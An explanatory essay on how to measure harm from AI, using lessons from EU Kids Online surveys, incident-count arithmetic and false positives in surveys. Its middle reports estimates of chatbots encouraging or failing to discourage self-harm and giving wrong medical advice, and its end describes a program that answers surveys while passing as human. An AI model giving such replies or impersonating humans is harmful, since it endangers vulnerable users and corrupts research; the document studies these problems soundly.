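# Measuring harm from AI in use: what research on children's online safety teaches

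## The difference between meeting a risk and being harmed

A large part of the public now uses artificial intelligence (AI) every day. Chatbots answer questions about health and money, cars drive themselves in some cities, and image generators can turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. Governments, insurers and the companies that sell these systems want to know how often they hurt people. Few published figures measure this. Most measure something that precedes harm or is only indirectly related to it, such as how many people use a chatbot, how many wrong answers a tester got out of it, how many people worry about it, or how many bad events newspapers reported.

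Researchers who study children on the internet ran into the same difficulty from about 2000. Their surveys asked children whether they had seen pornography or received a nasty message, and a new survey could easily set off a panic in the press. *Online risk, harm and vulnerability* (Livingstone, 2013) drew on EU Kids Online, a survey of children in 25 countries, and compared this work with road safety. Officials measure the danger of roads by dividing the number of children hurt in traffic by the number of children, then weighting the result by how bad the injuries are. The internet surveys did something closer to counting the children who cross the road. Livingstone called what they measured "the risk of the risk", meaning the chance of meeting something that might or might not end in harm.

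### From use to harm

A person with stomach pain who asks a chatbot what is wrong is using it. If the answer is wrong in a way that could hurt them, they have encountered a risk. If they follow the answer and get worse, they have been harmed, and the harm may range from one bad night to emergency surgery and months of recovery.

The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a trial in which members of the public worked through medical scenarios with a chatbot. One participant typed that "severe stomach pains" had lasted an hour, but left out details such as where the pain was and how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, when the right answer was gallstones. Because the participant was working from a scenario, the trial could record the encounter with a risk but could not show whether harm would follow. A real patient might have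 ignored the answer, called a doctor anyway, or gone to bed and woken up fine. Or the patient might have waited for days while the gallbladder became infected, and only in that case would the wrong answer have led to harm.

The evidence gets thinner with each step along this chain, and use is the easiest step to measure. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the health-policy research organisation KFF, found that 32% of adults in the United States had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says over 230 million people a week use it for health and wellness advice, a figure that the medical-journal editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) repeats.

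Researchers can study encounters with risk by testing chatbots. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes one such test, in which a team led from the University of California, Los Angeles, asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, nutrition and other subjects in February 2025. Half the answers were poor. The team wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which is a sensible way to find weak spots but can't reliably show what share of ordinary users get a poor answer. The results also cover only chatbots from early 2025.

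There is very little evidence on harm. In *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research and separated several outcomes: whether a system can produce false health content, whether the content spreads, whether people believe it, whether they change what they do, and whether anyone's health suffers. They warn that evidence at one stage does not necessarily apply to the next. They found many studies of how accurate the answers are, but none that establishes how often wrong answers injure patients.

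Revealing Reality's *Online Harms Feasibility Study* (2021), which the British government commissioned to find out whether online harm could be measured, argues that a count of bad content is usually a poor substitute for a count of harm. It gives the example of petrol, which can burn people. The amount of petrol in the world is almost no guide to the number of burns, because so much depends on who stores it, where and what for. The study makes an exception where good evidence firmly ties a kind of content to a bad outcome, in which case counting the content is a workable substitute. Advice that babies should drink water, one of the chatbot errors in the 2026 editorial, may be close to meeting that condition. Nobody has shown such a tie for most wrong answers to adults about their symptoms.

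As an invented example, suppose that 10 million people each have one conversation about symptoms with a chatbot in a year, and that 1% of them get a dangerously wrong answer. That makes 100,000 encounters. If one in ten of those people follows the bad answer, and one in fifty of those who follow it comes to harm, 200 people are harmed. A journalist could truthfully report 10 million conversations, 100,000 dangerous answers or 200 people harmed.

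The share of people with an encounter who then come to harm is the *conditional harm rate*. Here it is 200 out of 100,000, or one in 500. Livingstone once tried to estimate such a rate from real figures, for British children who go to meet someone they first got to know online. In a survey, 4% of 9- to 16-year-olds had done so, which would be about 280,000 out of seven million. The Child Exploitation and Online Protection Centre, a British police body, was receiving reports from about 1,000 children a year of being victimised online by adults. That gives a rate of roughly one in 300, though Livingstone cautioned that the calculation makes many assumptions. The 1,000 leaves out the many abused children who never report it, but presumably includes some who never went to any meeting, so the true rate could be higher or lower than one in 300.

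### How bad, for how long, and how many at once

A conditional harm rate still counts a fright the same as a death. Livingstone proposed that every study should state what type of harm it means (physical, emotional, psychological or social), how severe it is and how long it lasts. Safety engineers also consider severity, defining risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, but for decades they had in mind physical harm, meaning injury or damage to property and, later, to the environment. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk of What?* that for AI the definition should include psychological harm, partly because experience with social media showed that it matters. They would leave out "systemic" harms, such as the erosion of democratic norms, because existing methods of safety assessment cannot handle them. One can dispute where they draw the line, but anyone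 who counts harms has to write down beforehand what qualifies, a rule epidemiologists call a *case definition*.

Harms that build up slowly are easy to miss. Revealing Reality contrasts a child contacted by a dangerous adult, where one contact can be enough to cause harm, with a child who looks at unhealthy body ideals for years, where no single picture does much. Medical advice can cause both kinds of harm. A single wrong dose can cause harm, while a chatbot that tells someone every few weeks that a changing mole is probably nothing may do its damage over a year. Asking people about "a harmful answer" would miss the slower harm because each answer looks mild.

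Some measures of harm also depend on how long the harm lasts. EUPATI's *Incidence & Prevalence*, a teaching text for patients, defines *incidence* as the number of new cases in a given population during a given period. *Prevalence* is the share of a population affected, either on a certain date or at any time within a period such as twelve months. If bad advice causes 1,000 new cases of a complaint every month and each case clears up in a week, about 230 people have the complaint at any moment. If each case lasts two years, the number levels off at 24,000. Incidence is the same in both cases, and it is usually the better guide to whether a product is becoming more dangerous, because prevalence also includes lasting injuries from years ago.

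To compare incidence between products or years, researchers have to divide it by a quantity such as the number of people or how long they were observed. For AI, the natural divisor is often the number of conversations or miles driven.

### Two meanings of "exposure"

The word "exposure" has different meanings in research on child safety and on AI incidents. When child safety researchers write that 15% of teenagers had "exposure" to sexual messages, they mean that 15% received one, so exposure is the encounter they count in the numerator. Researchers who borrow from epidemiology to study AI incidents put exposure in the denominator. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the scale on which a system is in use, such as the miles that self-driving cars have covered. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*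 (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the opportunity for harm to occur. In epidemiology textbooks such as Rothman (2002), an exposure is also a suspected cause of disease, like smoking.

"Exposure to harmful chatbots tripled" might mean that three times as many people received a harmful reply, which would be alarming, or only that three times as many people used chatbots. From here on, *encounter* means meeting something that could cause harm, and *amount of use* means the number of people, conversations or miles in which harm could have occurred.

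### What a rising count can mean

Much of what the public hears about harm from AI comes from lists of reported cases, such as incident databases, which gather mostly news stories about AI going wrong. Abraham and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues, two groups with several members in common, both point out that such a count mixes three quantities:

recorded cases = amount of use × harm per unit of use × reporting probability

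The *reporting probability* is the chance that a harm that occurred is recorded. The equation holds by definition, provided no harm is listed more than once and nobody reports harms that never happened. Harm per unit of use equals the share of uses that lead to an encounter multiplied by the conditional harm rate.

In the invented chatbot's second year, its use triples. The company improves the model and the share of dangerous answers falls from 1% to 0.5%, so harm per conversation halves. But a lawsuit has drawn wide attention to the subject and doctors have begun to ask patients about chatbots, so a harm is now twice as likely to be recorded.

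| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about symptoms | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
| People harmed per 100,000 conversations | 2 | 1 | × 0.5 |
| People harmed | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Share of harms that reach the record | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Recorded cases | 10 | 30 | × 3 |

Recorded cases triple although harm per conversation halves, and 100 more people come to harm than the year before. A patient deciding whether to ask the chatbot needs to know the harm per conversation, while a health service that has to treat the injured needs to know the total. Recorded cases don't show either figure, because they change by a different factor from both. They can also fall while harm rises. If use doubles, harm per use rises by half, and the share of cases reported falls to a quarter of its previous level because journalists lose interest, recorded cases fall by 25% while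 three times as many people come to harm.

Reporting probability depends on six steps, which Mengesha and colleagues describe as a funnel. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI had a part in it, make a record, and pass the record to someone who reports it. Then the database has to pick the report up, and the case has to fit its definitions. If half of the cases get through each step, fewer than 2% end up in the database. The case of the patient with the infected gallbladder is probably lost at the second step, because a surgeon has little reason to ask what a chatbot told the patient.

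Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these quantities in a real case. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support over such thoughts. Using OpenAI's published percentages and estimates of how many people use chatbots, they calculated that there were about 4 million of these support-seeking conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, while bad replies rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Use therefore tripled while bad replies per conversation fell to about 0.55 of their earlier level, much the same pattern as in the table. The estimate applies OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbots, and the team's own uncertainty model gave only 59% weight to the conclusion that use rose while the rate fell. The team calls the bad replies "harm", but by the wording above they are encounters,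 and the calculation does not estimate how many of the people who received one then hurt themselves.

They fairly defend such rough work by pointing out that a trend can be sound even where the totals are badly off. If a source always misses the same share of cases, that share cancels out when one year is divided by another. This depends on the probability of a case being reported staying constant. With AI, that probability is the quantity most likely to jump, because a single well-publicised death can change what relatives, lawyers and reporters look for. Abraham and colleagues try to correct for this with deepfakes (realistic fakes of a person's face or voice) by using the volume of Google searches to measure public attention. This is better than nothing, though people may also search more because the harm is growing.

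### Whether the AI caused it

We often can't tell which harms an AI caused, though the discussion so far has assumed we can. People who use chatbots also fall ill and die for unrelated reasons, and with enough users there will be many such coincidences. If 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health in a week, and they die at a rate of one per thousand a year, roughly that of young adults, then about 4,400 of them will die within a week of asking even if every answer was perfect, and some of their conversations will look terrible in hindsight.

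*Attribution* means working out how much of the harm would not have happened without the AI. If the stomach patient would otherwise have gone to a doctor that evening, the chatbot caused the harm, but if he or she would have searched the web, found indigestion there too, and gone to bed, it probably changed nothing. What the user typed also matters. The researchers in The Star's account traced about half of the mistakes to users who left out important information. That is useful to anyone trying to redesign the product, but those cases still count, because real users do leave things out and any harm that follows still comes from the product in use.

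Surveys that ask people to judge for themselves what caused a harm give unreliable results. CP24's *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* (2026) reports on an online survey of 5,001 Canadians for the Canadian Medical Association. People who followed health advice from AI were five times as likely to report a bad effect on their health as a result as those who did not. The news report gives neither of the two rates behind this ratio, so they could be 1% and 5%, or 10% and 50%. People who follow a chatbot's advice may also be sicker to begin with, or have no family doctor, and either would raise their rate of bad outcomes whatever the chatbot told them. People who did not follow the advice also had much less reason to attribute a bad effect to it.

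Chatbots can prevent harm as well as cause it, and attribution has to cover both. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study, notes that accounts of patients who correctly diagnosed themselves with a chatbot are now common. About one in five of the Americans who use AI for health told KFF that cost or difficulty in getting care was a major reason, and some of them might otherwise get no advice at all. Mengesha and colleagues hold that a full analysis has to look at net harm, which is the harm AI causes minus the harm it prevents.

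Averted harm is even harder to count than harm, because people almost never report it. Suppose that in the invented chatbot's first year, one in 20,000 of its 9.9 million sound answers sent someone to hospital in time who would otherwise have stayed at home. That is 495 people, more than twice the 200 who came to harm, and none of them would appear in any database. On balance the chatbot did good, but the 200 are different people from the 495. Reporting only a net figure would hide the people who were harmed and the dangerous answers that the company still has to fix.

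## Asking children what happened and whether it upset them

The EU Kids Online network wrote questions that a nine-year-old could answer and that distinguished an encounter from a harm. In 2010 its interviewers visited 25,142 children aged 9 to 16, and their parents, in 25 countries. All the children already used the internet, so the percentages below are shares of young internet users, not of all children. *EU Kids Online*, the project's final report (Livingstone, Haddon and colleagues, 2011), describes the interviews and their results.

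### How the interviewers asked

Children can mislead an interviewer without meaning to. They may misunderstand a question, feel ashamed of the true answer, or infer from an adult's tone that something terrible is supposed to have happened to them. To guard against this, interviewers met children face to face at home, where the child was likely to be relaxed and the interviewer could check that a question had made sense. Children answered the sensitive questions in private, either on a computer screen turned away from the interviewer or on paper that went into a sealed envelope. Before the fieldwork, the team checked how children understood the questions, a step called cognitive testing, and translated the questions into 26 languages.

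The questions avoided the words "bully" and "stranger". Interviewers asked whether anyone had treated the child in a hurtful or nasty way, and whether the child had gone to meet in person someone they had first got to know on the internet. The child may consider that person a new friend, even if an adult might call them a stranger. Of the children who had gone to such a meeting, 57% had met a friend of a friend, and 48% had met someone with no link to their lives. The groups overlap because half of them had met more than two people in the past year. The word "stranger" would have been wrong for the first group and would have frightened some of the second into saying no.

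Interviewers also used an ordinary word to measure harm, asking whether anything on the internet had "bothered" the child. They explained that this included being uncomfortable or upset, or having a sense of seeing something not meant for them. They asked this before mentioning any danger. If they had asked about pornography and bullying first, the child would have known what adults considered upsetting, and might have searched for an example or kept quiet about something the interviewers hadn't mentioned.

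The team then asked about four risks: sexual images, sexual messages, bullying, and meeting an online contact in person. For each one, they asked whether it had happened, how upset the child had been, and what the child had done about it. In the table below, the second and third columns are shares of all children in the age group, while the last column covers only those who had the encounter.

| Encounter (ages) | Had it | Upset by it | Very / fairly / a bit / not at all upset, among those who had it |
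|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images online (9–16) | 14% | 4% | 5 / 9 / 14 / 72% |
| Sexual messages (11–16) | 15% | 4% | 4 / 8 / 12 / 76% |
| Bullying online (9–16) | 6% | 5% | 31 / 24 / 30 / 15% |
| Meeting an online contact in person (9–16) | 9% | 1% | 3 / 2 / 2 / 93% |

The last column gives a conditional harm rate for each risk, if upset counts as harm. Among 1,000 children like those in the sample, about 140 had seen sexual images online, 90 had gone to meet someone from the internet, and 60 had been bullied online. The images left about 7 of the 1,000 very upset, the meetings about 3, and the bullying about 19. Bullying was the rarest of the three but caused the most distress, because few bullied children were unaffected. Ranking the risks by the second column alone puts pornography and strangers at the top, as did much of the public alarm at the time, such as the American claim that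 one in five children online receives a sexual solicitation.

The figure for meetings is the least reliable. Livingstone and colleagues report that 11% of the children who went to a meeting were bothered or upset by it, but only 7% picked one of the three upset answers in the table. Perhaps some children were bothered by a meeting but not upset, and so answered "not at all". Either way the number is small. One per cent of the sample is about 250 children, few enough for some careless answers to shift the result.

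The team also asked little about what had gone wrong. Two thirds of the upset children had met someone about their own age. A fifth said the other person had said something hurtful, and a few said that something sexual had happened. A child could tick "very upset" after either a cruel remark or a sexual assault, and the scale does not distinguish between them. The researchers acknowledge that the consequences can be very serious in the rare cases where a meeting upsets a child.

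### Opinion, experience and what parents know

The team asked several similar-sounding questions about whether things on the internet bother children and got very different answers. When asked in general terms, 55% of children thought there were things on the internet that would bother people of about their age, but only 12% said that something had bothered them personally. Among parents, 8% thought that something had bothered their child.

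The 55% and the 12% can both be right. Children who have never seen anything nasty online may still know that it exists, and if one girl's photograph goes round her school, several hundred schoolmates may answer yes. An opinion question measures awareness, which spreads much further than harm does. The team's rule was to ask mainly about what had happened to the child within a set period, and the gap between the two figures shows how much that rule matters.

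Parents' answers are a poor substitute for interviewing children, even though the totals, 8% for parents and 12% for children, are fairly close. Of the parents whose child had been through something upsetting, 59% did not know about it. The 41% who did know make up about 5 of the parents' 8 percentage points, so the other 3 points must be parents who believed something had bothered a child who said nothing had. Roughly four in ten of the parents who answered yes therefore disagreed with their own child. Some of them may have been right, since not every child answers candidly, even in a sealed envelope. The two totals are close only because the parents who missed an upsetting experience were partly offset by those who reported one their child did not.

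Parents often did not know about particular encounters either. Among children who had seen sexual images online, 40% had parents who were unaware of it. The figure was 52% for sexual messages and 61% for meetings with online contacts. For sexual images, it rose to half among girls and younger children, who were more upset by what they saw.

### Who meets risks and who gets upset

The children who met the most risks online differed from those most upset by them. Those who met the most were older, did more online, liked thrills and felt confident of handling whatever came up (psychologists call this self-efficacy). The most upset were younger, less confident and less skilled, and did fewer things online. Children with psychological problems met more risks and were also more upset by them. Girls were more upset than boys by sexual images, although boys had seen more of them. Among children bullied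 online, 37% of the girls were very upset, compared with 23% of the boys.

One survey can't show why. A 15-year-old boy who looks for pornography finds what he wanted, whereas a 15-year-old girl in Turkey told interviewers that naked people popped up while she was playing games with her sister. Livingstone and colleagues suggest that seeking out new content may itself build resilience in some children. Teenage boys may also be less willing to admit, even in private, that something upset them. The explanation matters for policy, because if experience builds resilience, some encounters do children good in the long run. If the boys were only getting what they wanted, or were too proud to admit distress, showing ten-year-olds more such content would not make them more resilient.

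Older children are less likely to be upset by any one picture or message, but they see so many more that more of them are upset over a whole year. Among those aged 15 and 16, 15% said that something had bothered them during the year, compared with 9% of those aged 9 and 10. A government that wants to help the largest number of upset children should therefore focus on teenagers, while one that wants to prevent the worst reactions to a given picture or message should focus on the youngest children and those who already have other troubles. Livingstone and colleagues recommend doing both.

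Their main advice is that policy should aim to reduce harm, not necessarily how often children encounter risks. Children who do more online gain more skills but also meet more risks, so keeping them away from the risks also keeps them from learning. The 2010 results do lend some support to restriction. Children whose parents restricted their internet use more heavily met fewer risks and came to less harm, though they had fewer opportunities online. Parents restrict younger children more, which makes this comparison harder to interpret. People who accept all the survey's figures can still disagree about how much the lost opportunities matter, because that is a question of values.

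Differences between countries partly support this. In 2010 children in Finland and Denmark reported similar levels of risk, but the Danish children were more often upset. The network repeated the survey between autumn 2017 and summer 2019, with 25,101 children aged 9 to 16 in 19 countries, and published the results in 2020. According to LSE (2020), a post about those results on a London School of Economics blog, the share of children upset by something online in the past year ranged from 7% in Slovakia to 45% in Malta. In 2010 the range across countries was 6% to 25%.

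German children reported more risks than Slovak children but no more upset, while in Estonia and Spain even a few risks were associated with considerable upset. The post suggests that better safety provision in Germany may be the reason, and argues that governments could learn from countries where children face as much risk but less harm. Among children who met an online contact in person, the share who were fairly or very upset afterwards held steady over the decade, at 5% in 2010 and under 5% in most countries later.

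Some of the gap between countries may come from the way children answer questions. Slovakia and Malta also had the lowest and highest shares on a different question, whether children had spent less time with family, friends or schoolwork because of the internet (4% and 19%). Maltese children may be worse off on both counts, or they may be readier to say yes, perhaps partly because the Maltese researchers recruited children through schools and the Slovak researchers through households. Translation could matter too. "Bothered" is a mild word in English, and in languages without a good equivalent, translators may have to use a stronger word that fewer children would say yes to.

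### From 7% to 23%

The newest round surveyed 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries, using interviews and questionnaires, between April 2025 and April 2026. The most alarming result in the summary of the comparative study (EU Kids Online, 2026) is that 23% of children had been bothered or upset by something online in the past month, compared with 7% in 2020. Livingstone, a co-author, called this a sharp rise. At least four other things might have changed between the two rounds, and they need to be considered before reading the result as a rise in harm.

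The children's ages explain very little of the 16-point difference between the two rounds. The new figures start at 10 and the old ones at 9, and older children report more upset. In the first 25,592 questionnaires from the new round, only about a tenth of the children were aged 9 or 10. If the 2010 pattern of upset by age still held, a sample with that mix of ages would show 12.3% bothered, half a percentage point more than the 11.8% in a sample with equal numbers in each age band.

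The list of countries also changed, but that can't explain the rise either. Masaryk University's *Hateful comments, losing control over AI and data privacy* names the 19 countries in the new study, 15 of which were also in the 2020 study. Austria, Ireland, Latvia and Luxembourg replaced France, Germany, Lithuania and Russia. If every country counts about equally and nothing changed in the 15 that stayed, more than 75% of the children in the four new countries would have to have been upset in the past month to raise the average to 23%. In Ireland, only 33% were upset even once in a whole year, according to *Online Safety & Children's Digital Lives* (2026), the report on the Irish part of the survey by the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

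The wording of the question is a more serious worry. The general question in the 2020 round, as LSE printed it, asked about the past year, so the 7% for the past month must come from somewhere else, perhaps from a follow-up about how often the child had been upset. The new summary gives both percentages but not the questions behind them. If the 7% counted children who said they were upset "every month" or more often, and the 23% came from asking directly whether anything had upset them in the past month, a child upset just once in that month would count in the second figure but not the first. The percentage could then jump without any child being worse off.

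Figures like these depend heavily on the period used. In the Irish survey of children aged 9 to 17, the figure for the same respondents was 33% for "at least once in the past year" and 3% for "at least weekly".

This survey sometimes makes small changes to repeated questions. After the 2018 questionnaire, the network reordered the answers to the item on what parents allow their children to do online and dropped the option "I do not know if I am allowed to do this". Between 2010 and 2020, it also added "scared" to the list of feelings that count in the "bothered" question. There is no evidence that a change of this kind produced the 23%, but the two questions need to be compared side by side before anybody concludes that harm has tripled.

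The setting may have changed too. All the interviews in 2010 took place at home. In the 2020 round, nine countries drew their samples from households and ten recruited through schools. The four countries that have since left all sampled from households, and the network designed the new questionnaire for use in schools. Pupils in a classroom are away from their parents but may be sitting beside a friend, and it is hard to guess whether that makes an honest answer about upset more or less likely. Head teachers in several countries were also reluctant to let the youngest pupils take part because they feared complaints from parents, although the network had asked children of that age most of the same questions for years.

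There are also reasons to think part of the rise is real. The "2020" figure rests on interviews from 2017 to 2019, so the gap is closer to seven years than to six, with a pandemic in between. In 2010, 10% of children aged 11 to 16 had come across websites promoting anorexia in the past year, and 7% sites about self-harm. In the new study, 39% report content about ways to be very thin, and 37% content about physically hurting oneself. These questions may have changed too, but if anything like four times as many children now see this material, it would be odd if no more of them were upset. Upset has probably become more common, but the evidence does not yet show by how much.

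### What the survey asked about generative AI

The new round was the first in which the network asked about generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or pictures on request. *European children's use and understanding of Generative AI* (EU Kids Online, 2026) covers children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries who filled in the questionnaire between April and November 2025. Of these children, 72% had used generative AI in the past month for at least one of the listed purposes. Use rose from 45% at ages 9 and 10 to 86% at 15 and 16, and was as low as 40% in Ireland. Most of it was for schoolwork. About 15% had asked for advice on physical health and fitness, or had told the system their worries to get support.

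One of these figures looks wrong. In the Czech Republic the share of users is 100% in every age group and among both boys and girls, including all 502 children aged 9 or 10. In the Masaryk University article, a member of the Czech team accepts this figure and says that every Czech child surveyed had some experience of generative AI. The tables point to another possible explanation. Children ticked the purposes that applied to them, and the analysis left out anyone who gave no answer. If Czech children who had never used AI ticked nothing and were counted as missing answers, only users would remain. Taking the Czech Republic out lowers the average by only a point or two, but the case shows that even a carefully worded survey of thousands can produce an implausible figure.

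The AI questions cover use, the reasons for using it or not, and what children expect from it. None of them asks whether something a chatbot wrote had bothered the child. The network's first work on AI leaves out its most useful invention, the pairing of an encounter with its effect, so the results show how many children use the technology but not how many it has hurt. Other figures on AI from the new round are of the same kind as the old 55%. Masaryk University reports that 41% of children worry that AI may surpass human intelligence in a way that makes it impossible to control, an opinion a child can hold without having had a bad experience with a chatbot.

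The missing questions would be easy to write. A survey could ask children who tick "to share my worries and get support" whether any reply had made them feel uncomfortable or upset, how much, and what they did next. *Was bedeutet es heute wirklich, mit dem Internet aufzuwachsen?* (Lampert and O'Neill, 2026) reports that two thirds of European children regularly use AI, but until surveys ask such questions, that figure can only be counted as a measure of use.

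The network also held long interviews with 244 teenagers in 15 countries. Some had turned to chatbots for company when they were lonely or worried. The "bothered" question might miss any harm from this kind of use, even if somebody asked it, because conversations that harm a teenager, for instance by taking the place of friends, may well be pleasant.

### What a "no" can hide

A child who reports being "bothered" noticed something unpleasant, remembered it and was willing to report it, but was not necessarily harmed. Some children who say yes were uneasy for ten minutes after seeing a war on the news. Others say no although they have come to real harm without any distinct event, like the child Revealing Reality describes who spends years looking at unhealthy body ideals. Research for Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found that the most severe harm had followed encounters that built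 up over time, while children recalled single shocking incidents. If that holds generally, asking whether anything has "happened" will pick up the shocks and miss much of the worst harm.

This probably mattered in one case in the 2010 report. One in five girls aged 14 to 16 had seen a website promoting anorexia, but Livingstone and colleagues give no figure for how much it upset them, because the scale from "very" to "not at all" upset covers only the four risks in the table. Even if the scale covered these sites, a girl who visited one for encouragement would presumably say that it hadn't upset her.

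Even a child's report of not being upset can be interpreted in different ways. Marie Jaron Bedrosova of the Czech team says that most children who see hateful messages are upset by them and some are unaffected. She finds both reactions worrying, because indifference can mean that a child has come to see hatred as normal. The 2010 reading treats a child who isn't upset as having coped, while on her reading that child may have changed most. The questionnaire answer is the same either way, so only later information about the child could show which reading is right.

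Livingstone's reply starts from her distinction between risk and harm. Earlier work often ignored this distinction and assumed that any child who saw pornography was harmed by it. Livingstone and colleagues accept that society may judge, on moral grounds, that children should not see sexual material, but they add that only a minority of the children who saw it were upset and that some may have enjoyed it. The parents knew so little that there is no obviously better witness than the child. Lampert and O'Neill, both members of the network, still insist in their account of the 2026 results that encountering a risk does not necessarily lead to harm.

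Asking children whether something upset them is a good defence against adults who would count every encounter as an injury. It does little to answer the objection about slow harm, because children are also poor witnesses to harm that builds gradually. The measure works best for sudden events, such as a cruel message or a frightening video, and worst for habits. It misses slow damage but also counts passing discomfort, so it can't even serve as a minimum count of harm.

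The children were aware of harms that build up slowly. When interviewers asked an open question about what might bother people their age, a 14-year-old boy in Finland mentioned losing sleep and neglecting homework after too long on the computer, and a 15-year-old girl in Ireland described diet websites that lead people to make themselves vomit. But the children might not have connected such harms with one particular thing that had happened to them.

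Elsewhere in the same questionnaire, the team got round this by asking about consequences instead of feelings. Among children aged 11 to 16, 30% said that they fairly or very often had an experience such as neglecting friends, schoolwork or sleep in order to go online. That is two and a half times the share who had been bothered by something online, though the age groups differ slightly and a missed night's sleep is not always a harm. A child can report losing sleep without having decided that anything is wrong. Researchers could likewise ask teenagers who confide in chatbots how they have slept, how often they have seen their friends and whether they have put off talking to an adult. The researchers could then judge the harm themselves by comparing the answers with those of teenagers who don't use chatbots.

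## Errors in surveys of rare harms

In the EU Kids Online interviews, a child could hide a real upset or tick "upset" by mistake. When a harm is rare, these two kinds of error don't cancel out, because nearly all the children in the sample haven't experienced it and can only err by saying yes. Researchers call a mistaken yes a *false positive*.

Suppose a chatbot harmed 500 of 100,000 people (0.5%) last year, and 450 of those 500 report it in a survey of all 100,000. Of the 99,500 who were not harmed, 2% (1,990 people) wrongly say yes, perhaps because they misread the question, had a friend's bad experience in mind or clicked without reading. The survey result is 2.4%, almost five times the true rate, and about four in five of the people who said yes had not been harmed. Even if none of the 500 had reported harm, the result would have been about 2%.

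The table keeps the same two error rates and changes only how common the harm is.

| People who came to harm | People who say yes | Share of yes answers that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 82% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 30% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 8% |
| 50% | 46% | 2% |

At these error rates, the figure comes out too high for any harm that affects fewer than about one person in six, and too low for anything more common. Trends suffer as well. If the share of victims doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the survey result would creep up from 2.4% to 2.9%. If respondents merely became more careless, so that 3% wrongly said yes, it would jump to 3.4% without a single extra victim. (Software that flags harmful conversations runs into the same arithmetic.)

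David Hemenway of Harvard made this argument about guns in two 1997 papers, which the Harvard School of Public Health summarises in *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use*. Estimates of how often American civilians use a gun against an attacker ranged from 108,000 to 2.5 million times a year, depending on the survey. The higher figure is a little over 1% of American adults at the time, so if one adult in a hundred wrongly reported using a gun this way, false reports could account for most of it. *Defensive Gun Uses*, based on a new national telephone survey, also concluded that a few false reports can produce a large overestimate, even if everyone who really used a gun in self-defense denies it.

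Kleck and Gertz (1997), whose survey Hemenway was attacking, replied that he had offered no credible evidence of an "enormous problem of false positives" in their data. They had a point, because the arithmetic shows how few false answers it would take to produce the result, but not that people gave them. To correct a survey, one has to know its false-positive rate precisely. In the chatbot example, if a team that saw 2.4% believed its false-positive rate was 1%, it would conclude that 1.6% of people had come to harm, but if it believed the rate was 2.4%, it would conclude that almost nobody had.

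### Answering for the reward

Surveys can measure the rate of false yes answers by asking about something that practically nobody has done. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a large test of this kind by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In November 2024, Pew surveyed 11,114 adults from *opt-in panels*, whose members sign up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. Of these, 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920. In addition, 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Altogether, 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions.

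These rates are several times the 2% in the example. If 8% of unaffected people wrongly said yes, a harm that had really affected 0.5% of people would appear to affect 8.4%, and about nineteen in twenty of the yes answers would be false. Mercer attributes the false answers to some panel members saying yes to qualify for surveys aimed at particular groups, and others answering at random. Before any screening, 7% of the sample said yes to at least ten of fifteen ordinary yes/no questions. In an earlier Pew comparison, the figure was 8% for opt-in samples but only 1% to 2% for *probability samples*, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection.

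People who say yes to every question also make unrelated things look connected, which is a worse problem for research on AI than an inflated total. Suppose that 30% of honest respondents follow a chatbot's health advice, and that 1% have had a bad turn in their health whether they follow it or not. Suppose also that two in every hundred respondents say yes to both questions regardless of the truth. About 7% of those who claim to follow the advice will then report a bad turn, against 1% of the rest, so the chatbot will appear to multiply the risk by seven even though it has no effect. In the Canadian Medical Association's survey, people who followed AI health advice were five times as likely to report a bad effect, and a few such respondents could in principle account for that whole ratio.

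In opt-in polls, answers attributed to young adults are the least trustworthy, and many questions about chatbots concern this group. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young people* (2024) compared an opt-in poll about the Holocaust with a probability survey. In the opt-in poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's own sample (The Nation, 2024). In another Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Mercer thinks that many insincere respondents falsely claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly to get past the screening questions, so young people should not be blamed for these errors.

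### Answers that a machine wrote

Another worry is that programs may be answering surveys in place of people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that fills in surveys by itself. It passed as human 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Westwood calls the threat "potentially existential" in his paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, whose abstract is reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Two studies from 2026 differ widely on whether people are actually using such programs to cheat.

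Two studies estimate how common automated responses are in online surveys. The more reassuring one, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, was led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research. It covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. His team flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk as automated, and at most 1% on each of the other platforms. The flagged answers were poor, and more like those of older scripted bots than of a modern language model. The results of *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* are more worrying. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to catch AI.

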